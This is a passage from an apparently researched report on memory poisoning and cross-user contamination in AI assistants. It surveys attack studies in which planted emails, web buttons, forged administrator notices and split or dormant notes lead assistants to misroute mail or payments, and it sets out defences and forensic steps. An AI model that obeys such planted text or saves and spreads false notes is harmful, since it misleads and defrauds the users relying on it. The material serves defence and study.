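| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 82.5% | 95% | 80% | 63% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 65.0% | 95% | 82% | 51% |
| GPT-5.4 | 61.5% | 98% | 83% | 50% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.0% | 95% | 89% | 50% |
| GPT-5.5 | 46.5% | 96% | 79% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.5% | 94% | 60% | 3% |

The last column is only approximate, because Pulipaka and colleagues tested saving separately from the later stages, and the notes a model saves may be easier or harder to recall than the rest. Their own combined rates for such notes ranged from 3 to 66 per cent. Sonnet's advantage came almost entirely from refusing to save the notes. Once a false note was in its context, Sonnet acted on it 60 per cent of the time, so it would offer much less protection if another program saved notes carelessly.

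The attack rarely worked when the later task was unrelated to the note. The memory manager recalled such notes 13 to 18 per cent of the time, and the combined rate was at most 5 per cent.

Pulipaka and colleagues also tried 25 attacks on the public websites of three assistants. ChatGPT and Claude each saved the false note in 24 cases, and Kimi did in 22. They chose these attacks from ones that had already succeeded, so the result shows that the attacks also work on real products, but not how often a new one would work.

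*When Agents Remember Too Much* (Torres, Shrestha and Misra, 2026) describes the *GhostWriter* attack, in which an attacker sends an email or calendar invitation that the assistant processes automatically. One such email says that a colleague's address has changed. When the user later asks the assistant to write to that colleague, the message goes to the attacker.

Across 16 scenarios, five memory systems and four models, the assistants saved the planted text about 98 per cent of the time, and it changed their behaviour about 60 per cent of the time. Torres and colleagues say they measured the second figure after retrieval, so the rate for the whole attack may be somewhat lower. ExpeL, the system least vulnerable to this attack, stores records of past attempts and treats them as examples to learn from rather than as established facts. But it followed ordinary prompt injections 92 per cent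 of the time, far more often than the others.

### Why the benchmarks disagree

Three benchmarks from 2026 suggest very different levels of danger from memory poisoning. Dash and colleagues' MPBench compares six types of attack on two agents, OpenClaw and HERMES, running the same open model. On average, OpenClaw saved the planted text in 34 per cent of cases and acted on 17 per cent of what it had saved. HERMES saved it in 67 per cent of cases and acted on 65 per cent of what it had saved. Multiplying the two rates for each type of attack and averaging the results gives an overall success rate of about 5 per cent against OpenClaw and 43 per cent against HERMES.

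This eightfold difference comes from the software around the model. HERMES saves more freely and loads its saved notes into the context at the start of every session, while OpenClaw retrieves notes only when the agent decides to search its memory. The gap was widest for plausible false facts that contained no instruction. HERMES saved 64.5 per cent of them and OpenClaw saved 8.3 per cent.

*MemPoison* (Gao, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 1,227 cases at three levels of difficulty. At the first level, a single note is harmful by itself. At the second, the attacker splits the harm over several notes. One might record that a supplier has two accounts, another that the supplier wants large payments sent to the newer one, and a third the account number. At the third level, a note has no effect until a certain situation arises, such as the end-of-month report. Without defences, the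 poisoned memory produced the attacker's answer in 45, 52 and 77 per cent of cases at the three levels, and in 63 per cent overall.

*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) reports far lower figures. The researchers ran agents with five memory systems through 155 long series of tasks, planting one piece of text near the start. Four of the systems stored the text at least 97 per cent of the time, and the fifth, Mem0, stored it 61 per cent of the time. But in series that stayed within one field of work, the text affected only 8 to 21 per cent of later tasks. When the researchers tailored it to each memory system, it affected 9 to 46 per cent.

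The benchmarks count different things. In MPBench, the agent does the saving, and a note counts only if it contains the attacker's whole meaning. In MemoryDojo, the memory system receives a record of every session, and even a saved fragment counts, which helps to explain the higher saving rates. Gao and colleagues then ask a question designed to bring up the poisoned note, whereas Yang and colleagues count every later task, including many for which the note is barely relevant. The 63 per cent figure is therefore closer to the risk for a user whose question happens to bring up the note, while 8 to 21 per cent is closer to the risk for an average task.

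Yang and colleagues also tested agents whose memory already held about 50 harmless conversations. The planted text then affected at most 5.3 per cent of later tasks. Letta, the most affected system in the single-field tests with tailored text, was not affected. As in the re-test of MINJA, attacks looked strongest on an empty memory. But a small chance per task adds up over weeks of use. With Memora, the system behind the 5.3 per cent figure, the attack succeeded at least once in 45 per cent of the series.

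Planted text can also multiply, because an agent that acts on a poisoned note may save what it did as a new note. With the tailored attack on the memory system A-Mem, 63 per cent of the sessions that recalled any poison recalled at least one of these newer notes, so deleting only the original would not have removed all the poison.

A company choosing an assistant can't determine its own risk from any of these benchmarks, because the memory software and the content already in the memory each matter at least as much as the model. The company would learn more by planting a few harmless false notes in a copy of its own system and counting how often they come up.

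### Companies that hid instructions behind a button

The best-documented use of memory poisoning outside the laboratory is a marketing trick. In February 2026, Microsoft reported that companies had put "Summarize with AI" buttons on their web pages. Clicking one opened the visitor's own assistant with a prefilled request for a summary, along with an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it in future.

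Over 60 days, Microsoft's researchers looked at links to AI assistants in email traffic and found 50 different requests of this kind from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, including health and finance. All were real businesses, and one sold security products. Several needed no technical skill because they used ready-made tools, which their makers advertised as a way to improve a site's visibility in AI answers.

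These counts show that companies tried to influence assistants' memories, but not that they succeeded. Microsoft did not report how many people clicked, how many assistants saved the note, or whether any recommendation changed. It noted that the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that some previously reported behaviour in its own Copilot no longer occurred. The sample also missed any button whose link nobody had emailed.

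The method is still worth taking seriously because the request reaches the assistant as if the user had typed it, and assistants normally comply when a user asks them to remember something. Microsoft advises users to check where such a button leads before clicking, and to look through their assistant's saved memories for entries they don't recognise. Security teams can search emails and chat messages for AI assistant links containing words such as "remember" or "trusted source".

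### Asking before saving

The simplest defence is for the assistant to show the user each note and save it only if they agree. None of these studies measured how well this works. It should suit notes about the user, since the user knows whether they want their files uploaded to an unfamiliar address. It suits facts about the outside world less well. For example, an employee at Hollin Supplies, the fictional wholesaler, would probably approve a note with a supplier's new bank details because the email it came from looked genuine.

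The question also has to appear outside the conversation. In one type of MPBench attack, the planted text tells the agent to save something as soon as the user gives an ordinary sign of agreement. OpenClaw saved the text in 68 per cent of these tests and HERMES in 76 per cent, although the user had meant to agree to something else. A button shown with the exact note and its source would be harder to exploit than a "yes" in the chat.

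Frequent questions take up people's attention. If the assistant asked each of Hollin's 500 staff to approve four notes a day, that would make 2,000 questions. At ten seconds each, they would take the whole firm only about five and a half hours, but many people would soon agree without reading. Hollin would do better to ask only about notes that could change what the assistant does.

### Storing the source and separating facts from instructions

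A note with a recorded source lets the software treat an employee's own request differently from a stranger's email. Torres and colleagues built this into a defence called AM-Sentry, which has three levels of strictness. At the middle level, a model scores each proposed note from 0 to 1 for usefulness (u), reliability (r), how much it resembles an instruction (t) and how well the source is known (o). The software saves the note only if

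0.6u + 0.4r > 0.4 and t × (1 − o) < 0.6

The second condition is meant to block instructions from unknown senders. An instruction scores 1 for t and an untrusted email scores 0.2 for o, which gives 1 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.8, and the software rejects the note. But contact information scores only 0.1 for t, so a stranger's email that gives a false address for a colleague scores 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 and passes. It also passes the first condition if the model rates it essential, even with a reliability of zero. An instruction from a client, with a source score of 0.5, also gets through.

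The middle level therefore performed poorly, letting in at least 70 per cent of the poisoned notes with GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The strictest level uses a seven-point checklist, which includes a direct question about whether a note could do harm. It also uses a second model to check for signs that the text has manipulated the first. This level let in 15 per cent of the poisoned notes on average with three of the models, but 77 per cent with the small Llama model, which had difficulty applying the checklist.

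AM-Sentry can also screen notes again when the assistant recalls them. Adding this screen to the strictest level cut the success rate of the whole attack to below 12 per cent with the three better models and to about 20 per cent with Llama. The agents' answers got slightly worse, mostly losing between 0.01 and 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1 for how closely they matched the correct answers. Torres and colleagues chose the weights by intuition and did not test attackers who knew about the defence.

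Attackers who adapt to a defence can make it much less effective. Pulipaka and colleagues wrote a system prompt that told models not to form memories from outside documents, and refined it automatically. With this prompt, Kimi K2.6 saved 6 per cent of false notes about preferences and beliefs, down from 95 per cent. After the attacker adapted to the prompt, Kimi saved 65 per cent. Marking outside text with tags and adding a simpler warning held up better. After the attacker adapted to this defence, Kimi and GPT-5.5 each saved 3 per cent, but DeepSeek still saved 56 per cent.

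Filters for prompt injection also struggle with false facts, as AM-Sentry's middle level does. PromptArmor, the best filter in MPBench, caught 84 per cent of attacks with obvious signs such as commands, but only 42.5 per cent of those that looked like ordinary information. Torres and colleagues found a wider gap with their version of PromptArmor, which caught 85 per cent of planted text with a commanding tone and 6 per cent of planted text that was polite or descriptive.

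Source labels can also be wrong when a link fills in the user's request. A "Summarize with AI" button on a company's website does this, so a system that records "user" as the source would give the company's text the highest trust. The software should label pre-filled text as coming from the site that supplied it.

### Checks that look at one note at a time

Most checks examine a note once, just before the assistant saves it. Gao and colleagues compared a dozen defences and found that such checks worked much better on single harmful notes than on split or dormant ones. The table shows how often the attack still succeeded and how often the agents answered correctly without an attack.

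| Defence | Single note | Split notes | Dormant note | Correct without attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 52% | 77% | 94.4% |
| Favouring reliable sources at recall | 44% | 17% | 72% | 94.0% |
| Consistency check before saving | 5% | 23% | 28% | 93.7% |
| A model judges each note before saving | 12% | 22% | 19% | 93.8% |
| Several defences combined | 4% | 12% | 14% | 93.8% |
| Filter for unusual wording | 50% | 45% | 69% | 61.3% |

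Split notes pass screening because each one is harmless alone, and a dormant note passes because it looks like a normal office rule. However, split notes only work if the assistant recalls all the pieces together. Favouring reliable sources made this less likely, which probably explains why it helped so much against split notes and hardly at all against other attacks.

The standard filter for unusual wording did more harm than good, stopping few attacks while badly degrading ordinary answers. The combined defence lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. But these tests cover a limited set of tasks, so they could miss the loss of a useful note that none of those tasks required.

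### Trust scores and expiry dates

Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues gave each proposed note a trust score based on several checks, including whether its code was safe and its answer relevant. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the system rejected all 23 notes it scored, so the agent remembered nothing. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, it accepted 82 of 151 notes, 54 of them malicious, and gave all 82 a perfect score.

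The scores reflected the judge's confidence more than the truth of the notes, and a well-written lie can make the judge confident. Gao and colleagues got better results with a version of the same defence, which cut the overall attack success rate from 63 to 27 per cent. A trust score may therefore help as one check among several, but a company should look at what its system accepts and rejects before relying on it. Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues suggest comparing a note with a protected database, which would catch a false patient number however convincing the explanation.

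The same system lowered a note's trust as it aged, but the experiments didn't really test this, because one memory was empty and the other was full of poisoned notes with perfect scores. Dong and colleagues point out that an attacker can get around expiry by planting a note shortly before the victim asks. Old notes don't reliably lose their effect on their own either. In Yang and colleagues' longer task series, the effect weakened over time in four memory systems, but after more than 30 tasks it was still about 15 per cent in Letta.

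An expiry date limits how long an undiscovered note can do harm. It also deletes useful notes, and an employee who has to repeat their preferences every month may stop using the assistant. Hollin could delete notes from outside emails after 30 days and keep notes written by employees until those employees change them.

### Looking for attacks across sessions

An attack that builds up over many sessions may look harmless in each one. *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) tested whether a model could spot such attacks by reading the messages sent to an agent. The test had 26 attacks, some of them on memory, and 28 harmless series of sessions, half of which resembled attacks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the judge throughout, reading either one session at a time, the complete log, or only the 50 most unusual messages.

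At first all three methods did well, catching 26, 23 and 25 of the attacks. Azarafrooz then had another model reword the messages in the 113 attack sessions that the single-session judge had flagged, and 90 of those sessions got past it. After the rewording, the single-session judge caught 14 attacks, the judge reading the complete log caught 13, and the judge reading the selection caught 19. The complete log fitted easily into the model's context, so the judge reading it had all the evidence but still missed half the attacks. It seems to have accepted the reworded messages as authorised work.

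The selection also caused fewer false alarms. It flagged 3 of the 14 harmless series that resembled attacks, compared with 7 for the complete log and 9 for single sessions. Its lead after the rewording may be partly due to the test's design, because the rewording targeted the judge of single sessions and not the selection. An attacker who knew how the system chose its 50 messages could try to keep the important ones out. With three false alarms in 14 difficult cases, a person would have to review what the system flags before anyone blocked an account.

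### Rules for writing to memory

No filter reliably recognises a plausible false fact, so the safest course is to keep the facts that would do the most harm if they were false out of memory. As with the wiki, Hollin's assistant should take bank details from the accounting system, and it can take colleagues' addresses from the staff directory. The table gives rules based on this approach.

| Proposed note | Rule |
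|---|---|
| An employee's own preferences | Save to that employee's memory after they approve the exact text |
| A fact from an outside email or web page | Save as a claim with its source, for 30 days |
| An instruction found in a document, email or link | Don't save |
| Bank details, addresses and permissions | Don't save; look them up in the official record |
| A summary of a long session | Leave out text from outsiders, or keep its source attached |
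| A new skill or a general note for all staff | Hold until a named person approves it |

The third rule will sometimes discard a useful instruction, such as a customer's request to send all invoices to a new department. The employee who handles that customer can enter the instruction by hand. Under the second rule, the assistant can answer that an email of a certain date gave a new delivery time, instead of presenting that time as settled.

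General notes are the riskiest because they can also spread an honest mistake from one conversation to colleagues who weren't part of it. If the assistant proposed 30 of them a week and each took two minutes to check against its source, the reviewer would need an hour a week.

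## Keeping apart users who share one assistant

An assistant in a group chat can pass one person's text on to another without saving any notes, because it reads everyone's messages before it replies. This lets a colleague ask a follow-up question without explaining the project again, but it also means an instruction one member gives for their own work can change the answers other members get.

### Assistants that serve a whole channel

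OpenAI began testing group chats in ChatGPT in November 2025. In *Introducing group chats in ChatGPT* (2025), it promised never to share a user's personal memory with the group. That keeps private information out of the group but doesn't protect members from false information that another member posts. OpenAI is now withdrawing the feature. According to *Retiring group chats in ChatGPT*, nobody has been able to create or join a group chat since July 9, 2026, although existing groups outside the UK can still exchange messages for now.

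Anthropic went further in June 2026 with Claude Tag, which is still in public beta. Each Slack channel gets one Claude that works with everyone in it (*Introducing Claude Tag*, 2026). By default, anyone in the company's Slack workspace can give it a task, though an owner can restrict this (Anthropic, *Claude Tag*). Each thread runs as a separate session, but a session can also read the channel's history (Anthropic, *How it works*). Anyone in the channel can redirect a colleague's task by replying in its thread.

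According to Anthropic, Claude Tag keeps two kinds of notes for channels. Channel notes apply to one channel, and Claude reads them while working there. Workspace notes hold things like company-wide conventions. Claude can save them from any public channel and reads them in every channel, including private ones. Anyone in a channel can ask Claude to add to or correct its notes.

These rules protect secrets better than they protect against poisoning. Claude can't add to the workspace notes from a private channel, so what it learns in the finance team's private channel stays in that channel's notes. But it does read the workspace notes there, so a false note from a public channel can still reach the finance team. To prevent this, a sensitive channel would have to ignore notes that less trusted people can create.

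The security company Pluto Security tested Claude Tag in July 2026. At the time, public channels shared their memory across the workspace, according to an earlier version of Anthropic's *What Claude Tag remembers*. Pluto Security's *Inside Claude Tag* describes how the testers saved a harmless made-up fact in one public channel. When Claude saved the note, it described it as available in "this channel", but it then repeated the fact word for word in another channel, to a user who had never belonged to the first. It later brought up the fact in reply to a broad question that didn't mention it.

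The testers also tried prompt injections in Slack messages, GitHub issues and documents, and Claude refused them all. The planted fact probably got through because it contained no instructions. Anthropic has since separated channel notes from workspace notes, so a fact saved for one channel should now stay there, but a false workspace note would still spread.

### Why defences against prompt injection don't fit

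Many defences against prompt injection separate instructions from data. The user gives the instructions, and anything the assistant reads in a web page or an email is data that it shouldn't obey. In a group, every member is a user whose instructions the assistant is supposed to follow, so a filter that flagged every instruction would flag much of the conversation. The assistant needs to work out whom each instruction applies to. For example, a manager who asks for tables instead of charts in one report may not want them in everyone's reports.

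Models get little training in keeping users apart. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* that training conversations normally have a single user role. When several people write to the assistant, the software puts all their messages into that role and adds their names as ordinary text.

One study tested 26 models in simulated offices. In one task, the assistant had to find a meeting time that suited several people. When four of the models repeated the task with the same calendars but a single organiser answering for everyone, they found a valid time 15 to 32 percentage points more often. Much of the difficulty therefore came from keeping track of separate people.

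Newer models handle groups of users better but still do worse when colleagues' requests conflict. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 94.2 per cent on following instructions when the requests were compatible, and 86.8 per cent when they conflicted and it had to follow the person with more authority. GLM-5.3's score fell from 94.2 to 91.2 per cent.

One person's requests can also make an assistant less helpful to others. When an authorised employee asked GPT-5.2 for confidential information with nobody else present, the model scored 99.5 out of 100 for helpfulness. With other people in the conversation, including some who weren't authorised, the score fell to 60.3. Someone might make a shared assistant nearly useless to colleagues by repeatedly asking it for things it should refuse.

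### An attacker in the group

In *MURMUR*, Patlan, Sheng and colleagues (2025) measured how often cross-user poisoning works in three simulated workplaces: an airline's customer service, an office with email and shared files, and a Slack workspace. They combined 111 ordinary tasks with 14 attacks to make 495 test cases, and used a language model to play the innocent users.

In each case, the attacker first told the assistant to do something extra for everyone from then on, such as sending a message to an outside address before every office task. Another user then asked for help with something else. The attack succeeded if the assistant carried out the extra action while helping that user.

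| Model | Cross-user poisoning | With an input filter | Standard prompt injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 84.9% | 56.3% | 0–1.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 69.4% | 43.3% | 0–1.9% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 51.0% | 30.7% | 0.4–3.8% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 18.8% | 6.8% | 1.7–1.9% |

The first two columns of results average all three workplaces, while the last gives the range for the office and Slack only. The filter, from the company Protect AI, checks incoming messages for signs of injection. It stopped more than a third of the attacks that otherwise succeeded on GPT-4.1, but most still worked. Patlan and colleagues consider stricter filters impractical because they would block too many normal requests.

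The two kinds of attack probably differ less than the table shows. Patlan and colleagues describe cross-user poisoning as using ordinary-looking messages, but the messages in their experiments also contained forged text, including a notice from a system administrator, a reply in which the assistant agreed, and a record that it had saved the rule. The standard injections used simpler templates, so some of the success of cross-user poisoning may have come from the forgery rather than from confusion about who was speaking.

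Chat software could make this forgery harder by keeping the labels that identify each speaker separate from anything a member can type. That wouldn't stop a member from openly asking the assistant to do something for everyone. An open request might work less often than a forged one, but a filter would also be less likely to flag it, and the experiment doesn't show which effect is larger.

### Five tasks after one attack

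Patlan and colleagues also ran sessions in which one attack came before five tasks for other users. The attack affected at least one task in about 59 per cent of the Slack sessions, 61 per cent of the airline sessions and 86 per cent of the office sessions. In more than half of these affected sessions, it affected at least four of the five tasks. The attacker did not need to act again, because the planted text stayed in the history that the assistant read for each task.

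The average number of affected tasks also rose when more tasks ran at once. Patlan and colleagues take this as a sign that the model was mixing up the tasks, but the number would rise even if each task were no more vulnerable, because there were more tasks to affect. GPT-4.1 also did worse on ordinary tasks, without any attack, when several ran together, which is better evidence of confusion.

The researchers then attacked two real products, using only their own accounts. Continua, an assistant for group chats, had safeguards against carrying one user's instructions over to another. The researchers got past these safeguards, and the assistant put their link into another user's reminder. ElizaOS, an agent that can send cryptocurrency, sent a payment to the attacker's account instead of the one the user had named. Because ElizaOS shares one memory across platforms, text planted on Discord also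 redirected a payment requested on X. The payments shown were made on a test network, where the coins have no real value.

These experiments used models from the first half of 2025. Newer models may be better at spotting forged notices, but greater ability alone may not help. Among the three GPT-4.1 models, the attack worked most often on the most capable one, perhaps because that model was best at following instructions.

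Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the experiment on the leading models of late 2026. In Pluto Security's test, Claude Opus 4.8 refused every injection but passed on the planted fact. Yang, Zhu and colleagues found that newer models still made mistakes when users' requests conflicted, but didn't test cross-user poisoning. As with memory attacks, a company would learn more by planting harmless rules in its own assistant than from the 2025 figures.

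### One colleague's rule in another's work

The same thing can happen when nobody means any harm. Suppose a hospital manager asks an assistant how many patients came in "last year" and explains that this means the past 12 months. Another manager later asks the same question but means the last calendar year. If the assistant reuses the first manager's definition, the second gets a wrong count with no sign that it is wrong.

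In *No Attacker Needed*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) call this unintentional cross-user contamination. They wrote 34 reasonable local rules and paired each with up to three later tasks that it could affect. The GPT-4o agents had completed all these tasks correctly without the rules. Some tests used MURMUR's Slack workspace, where users share a chat history. The others used a medical agent with a shared memory, the kind of set-up that the MINJA attack exploited.

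| Where the rule was stored | Later results it changed | After cleaning |
|---|---|---|
| Slack chat history | 57% | 6% |
| Memory, first hospital database (eICU) | 71% | 33% |
| Memory, second hospital database (MIMIC-III) | 60% | 41% |

In Slack, rules that changed what a word or channel meant affected 83 per cent of later results, the most of any type. In one example, a user and the assistant agreed that the channel called "general" was only for official announcements. The assistant later posted another user's survey in a smaller channel, although that user had asked for the one with the most members. Rules about procedure affected 67 per cent of results. Rules about processing or presenting information, such as always ending a summary with an action item, affected 20 per cent.

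For the cleaning in the last column, a language model rewrote each exchange before it was stored, keeping the facts and removing personal preferences, local definitions and local procedures. This worked well for chat messages. But the medical agent also stored the program code it had written for earlier questions, and that code still contained the rule after the cleaning had removed it from the text. If a stored program rounds every cost to a whole number, the next user's costs may be rounded too.

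Many teams want their assistant to learn local conventions, so a cleaner that removes all of them would also make it less useful. These tests didn't measure that drawback. A better cleaner would keep each convention and record who it applies to.

Yang, Li and colleagues chose rules that could cause errors and tested them on related tasks. Their percentages are therefore closer to the risk of contamination once one colleague has stated a misleading rule and another has asked a question it affects. They don't show how often contamination happens in an ordinary office.

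In a team whose members trust one another, honest mistakes are probably more common than attacks. Suppose 40 people at Hollin Supplies, the fictional wholesaler, use the shared channel, and each states one local rule a month. If one rule in 20 later spoils someone else's answer, that makes two errors a month. An attack requires a malicious colleague, a stolen account, or hostile text that someone pastes in, but it may do far more damage because the attacker chooses the action. Attacks deserve more attention in a public Discord server that strangers can join.

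One such error might begin when a buyer comparing suppliers in Hollin's channel tells the assistant to give prices without VAT. Two days later, someone in accounts asks how much the firm owes for a delivery of cement. The invoice is for £12,000 plus 20 per cent VAT, or £14,400 in total. The assistant answers £12,000, and Hollin underpays by £2,400.

### Splitting the history by task

One remedy is to show the assistant only the messages that belong to the current task. Patlan and colleagues had a small model read each person's first message and assign that person to an existing task group or a new one. The assistant then saw only that group's history. With GPT-4.1, no attack succeeded in any of the three workplaces.

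The effect on ordinary tasks varied between workplaces. The share completed correctly fell from 81 to 67 per cent in Slack and from 47 to 44 per cent for the airline, but rose from 72 to 75 per cent in the office. Patlan and colleagues attribute the losses to sorting mistakes, which kept people from information they needed.

The attackers in this test didn't try to join anyone else's task. An attacker who asked about the same order as the intended victim could end up in the victim's group, where this method offers no protection. An attacker might also open several accounts to get into several groups.

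People can sort the messages themselves by starting a new thread for each task. This avoids the classifier's mistakes, but it works only if the software stops the assistant from reading other threads. Claude Tag gives each thread its own session, but a session can read the rest of the channel. At Hollin, fully separate threads would keep the buyer's VAT rule away from accounts, unless both were discussing the same order in the same thread.

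### Labelling speakers

Telling the model who wrote each message has achieved little by itself. Yang, Zhu and colleagues tried three ways of marking names, and the choice made little difference to how well models guarded confidential information.

In another test, the researchers gave four models a verified list of everyone's identity, role and authority, along with a procedure for settling conflicts. The score for carrying out instructions rose by 7.3 points for Qwen3-30B and fell by 5.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. For GPT-5.2 and GPT-4o-mini, the changes were small enough to be due to chance.

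Models may also infer a person's authority from their job title. The researchers told the models that authority depended on who owned the task, then gave the most authority to someone with a junior title. Claude Sonnet 4.5's score fell by 6.7 points, while the other three models were hardly affected. At Hollin, a warehouse assistant may know more about a delivery than a director, so a model that favours senior people would sometimes follow the wrong person.

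Labels are still worth having because other safeguards, such as checking a person's permissions or finding out who introduced a rule, depend on knowing who wrote each message. Software should take the name from the account that sent the message, never from the text. ElizaOS didn't verify the messages in its history, so invented entries looked the same as real ones.

### Permissions for each person

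Claude Tag normally gives everyone in a channel the same access to the tools an administrator has connected. Anthropic's *Agent identity in Claude Tag* (2026) explains that several people may direct one task, so no single person's permissions would always be the right ones. As a result, a member who can't open a code repository may still be able to have Claude read it. Administrators can limit a channel's access to what its least trusted member should have. Anthropic also plans to add a check on whether the person asking has permission.

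Claude Tag already separates users when it works with their personal calendars or email accounts. According to Anthropic's *Personal connectors*, Claude uses these tools only for their owner's requests, and by default it asks the owner first. During such a task, it is meant to treat other members' messages as information, not instructions. This restores the separation that defences against prompt injection depend on, because only one person is giving instructions, but it also means colleagues can no longer help direct the task.

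Software should enforce permissions wherever possible, since models do so unreliably. In tests by Yang, Zhu and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 5's score for protecting confidential information fell from 99.7 to 91.1 over ten rounds of conversation. A database that checks who is asking before it releases a salary applies the same check every time. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 99.9 for protecting information but only 60.4 for helping people who were entitled to it.

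Permissions limit what an attacker can reach, but they don't prevent every kind of contamination. At Hollin, the accounts clerk was allowed to see the cement invoice, and the buyer was allowed to ask for prices without VAT. The assistant made an error by applying the buyer's rule to the clerk's question.

### Confirming a rule before it applies to others

The most direct fix for the VAT error is to apply a new rule only to the person who gave it until somebody confirms that it should apply to others. Yang, Li and colleagues similarly suggest recording which user and task each stored item came from, and running a new check before using it in anyone else's work. Neither they nor Patlan and colleagues tested this.

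As with general notes in memory, a named person should confirm the rule. This should be someone other than the person who proposed it, because an attacker would confirm their own rule. If a quarter of the 40 monthly rules were meant for everyone, ten would need checking each month, which should take only a few minutes.

Recurring tasks need the same check. In Pluto Security's test, one member set up a daily job for Claude with a single sentence and no approval from anyone else. Such a job can continue after its creator leaves the company. A request to post a supplier's latest prices every morning may be harmless, but someone responsible for the channel should know about it.

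The software could also show any local rule behind an answer. If the reply about the cement invoice had included the line "excludes VAT, as purchasing requested on Monday", the clerk would probably have noticed the mistake. The software should add this line, rather than the model, because an attacker can tell the model not to mention a rule. The assistant should take amounts owed, like bank details, from the accounting system.

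### Stored answers to similar questions

People can affect one another's answers even if they never share a conversation. To save time and money, some services use a semantic cache, which stores past questions with their answers. When a new question arrives, the software compares its meaning with that of the stored questions by using vectors, as in document search. If the similarity reaches a set threshold, the service returns the stored answer without running the model. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Similarity to Vulnerability*, report that providers including AWS and Microsoft have adopted such caches, often sharing them between customers.

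An attacker can exploit this by sending a question that produces a harmful answer but has a vector close to that of a question somebody else will ask. The cache stores the answer and later returns it to the other person. In tests by Zhang, Liu and colleagues, the victim's question matched the attacker's entry 86 per cent of the time. In a test on agents, whose caches also store planned actions, the rate was 90.6 per cent. The attackers didn't need access to the service's encoder because they could prepare the attack on a public one.

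The threshold involves a trade-off. A low one saves more computation but treats more unrelated questions as the same. Let h be the share of questions that the cache answers, and r the share for which the stored answer would be correct. The share of cached answers that are wrong is then at least

1 − r/h

If the cache answers 40 per cent of questions but has a correct answer for only 30 per cent of all questions, at least a quarter of its answers are wrong. This can happen without an attacker. Two employees may use the same words to ask how many days of holiday they have left, and a cache that compares only the wording would give the second person the first person's answer.

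*LaCache* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence that also checks the start of the answer. When the cache finds a match, a small model writes roughly the first 20 tokens of a fresh answer, and the software returns the stored answer only if it begins similarly. In their experiments, this reduced attackers' successful matches to nearly zero and kept more than 90 per cent of the cache's benefit for ordinary users.

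LaCache relies on the false answer differing noticeably from the true one near the beginning. That is likely if the attacker wants to insert an advertisement or a refusal, but less likely if the answers differ only in a bank account number, since both may begin with the same sentence about the supplier. The mathematical guarantee that Liang and colleagues give for their method doesn't cover this case, because it assumes the answers differ in meaning by a certain amount.

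Giving each customer a separate cache would stop outsiders from planting answers, but would also produce fewer matches. Hollin's own staff could still affect one another, so the firm should also turn off the cache for payments and for any question whose answer depends on who is asking.

### Requests processed in the same batch

Providers also process many users' requests together in batches to make better use of their hardware. The requests don't share any text, but the size of the batch can change the order in which the hardware adds up numbers. Computers round as they go, so a different order can give a slightly different total. Occasionally this changes which word the model ranks first, which then changes the rest of the answer. Some models send each token to one of several specialised parts, and if each part can take only a limited number of tokens per batch, one user's tokens can displace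 another's.

This would be a difficult way to poison someone's answers, because the attacker would have to get into the victim's batch and would have little control over what changed. Batch effects are more likely to confuse an investigation. If the clerk at Hollin repeats the question about the cement invoice and gets a different answer, that alone doesn't show that anyone's message caused the first answer. An investigator would need to ask the question several times with the buyer's message in the history and several times without it.

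## Tracing and removing contamination

When an assistant gives several people the same wrong answer, an investigator should first find out whether the fault is in the weights or the context. The next steps are to stop the error from spreading, find and remove its source, test again, and tell the people affected.

Suppose six people in three departments at Hollin Supplies, the fictional wholesaler, report that the assistant called Northmoor Cement the firm's preferred supplier. Hollin has no such arrangement.

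### Weights or context

The simplest test is to ask the same question in a new session with memory, document search, chat history and stored answers switched off. If the false recommendation disappears, the stored text is probably responsible. But a backdoored model might need a trigger contained in that text, so Hollin should also repeat the test with last month's weights.

The table shows invented results for two possible causes, with 20 attempts in each set-up.

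| Weights | Stored text | False answers if memory is poisoned | False answers if the last retraining was poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| This month's | On | 18 | 17 |
| This month's | Off | 0 | 15 |
| Last month's | On | 17 | 0 |
| Last month's | Off | 0 | 0 |

The source of a false answer can be narrowed down by testing the new model and last month's version, each with and without the stored text. A poisoned memory misleads both versions, while a poisoned update affects only the new one. If the false answer appears only when the new version reads the stored text, the text may contain a trigger. If both versions give the false answer without the stored text, the poison predates last month's version and may be in the pretrained model.

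Each set-up needs repeated attempts because answers vary. Even a result of 0 in 20 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 14 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level.

If the fault is in the context, Hollin can switch memory, the wiki and the chat history back on one at a time. The log then shows which items the assistant loaded, and the investigator can test each one alone. Removing items one at a time is less reliable, because if two notes contain the same false claim, removing either one leaves the answer unchanged.

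Software can't yet do this search reliably. In *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) adapted an automatic memory auditor for a test of 150 cases. The auditor removed only 31 per cent of the faulty memories, even though it could check its guesses against the correct answers.

### Quarantine before deletion

Deleting a false note as soon as someone finds it can destroy the evidence of where it came from and what the assistant made from it. The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) recommends quarantining the item and recording its connections before deleting it. Hollin should keep a copy of the note but stop the assistant from loading it.

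Hollin should also stop the assistant from saving new general notes and postpone the monthly retraining, since staff may have given the false answer a thumbs-up. If the weights are suspect, Hollin can return everyone to last month's version during the investigation. A model with 8 billion parameters is about 16 gigabytes, so a year of monthly versions would fit on an ordinary disk.

### What the assistant made from the note

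Suppose the false claim came from a supplier's email, which the assistant condensed into a general note. This dependency graph shows what happened next. Each arrow means that the assistant or a person used one item to produce another.

```
supplier's email
  └─> general note
        ├─> weekly summary  <── contract register
        ├─> skill for comparing cement quotes
        └─> answer to a buyer
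              └─> thumbs-up
                    └─> next month's training data
```

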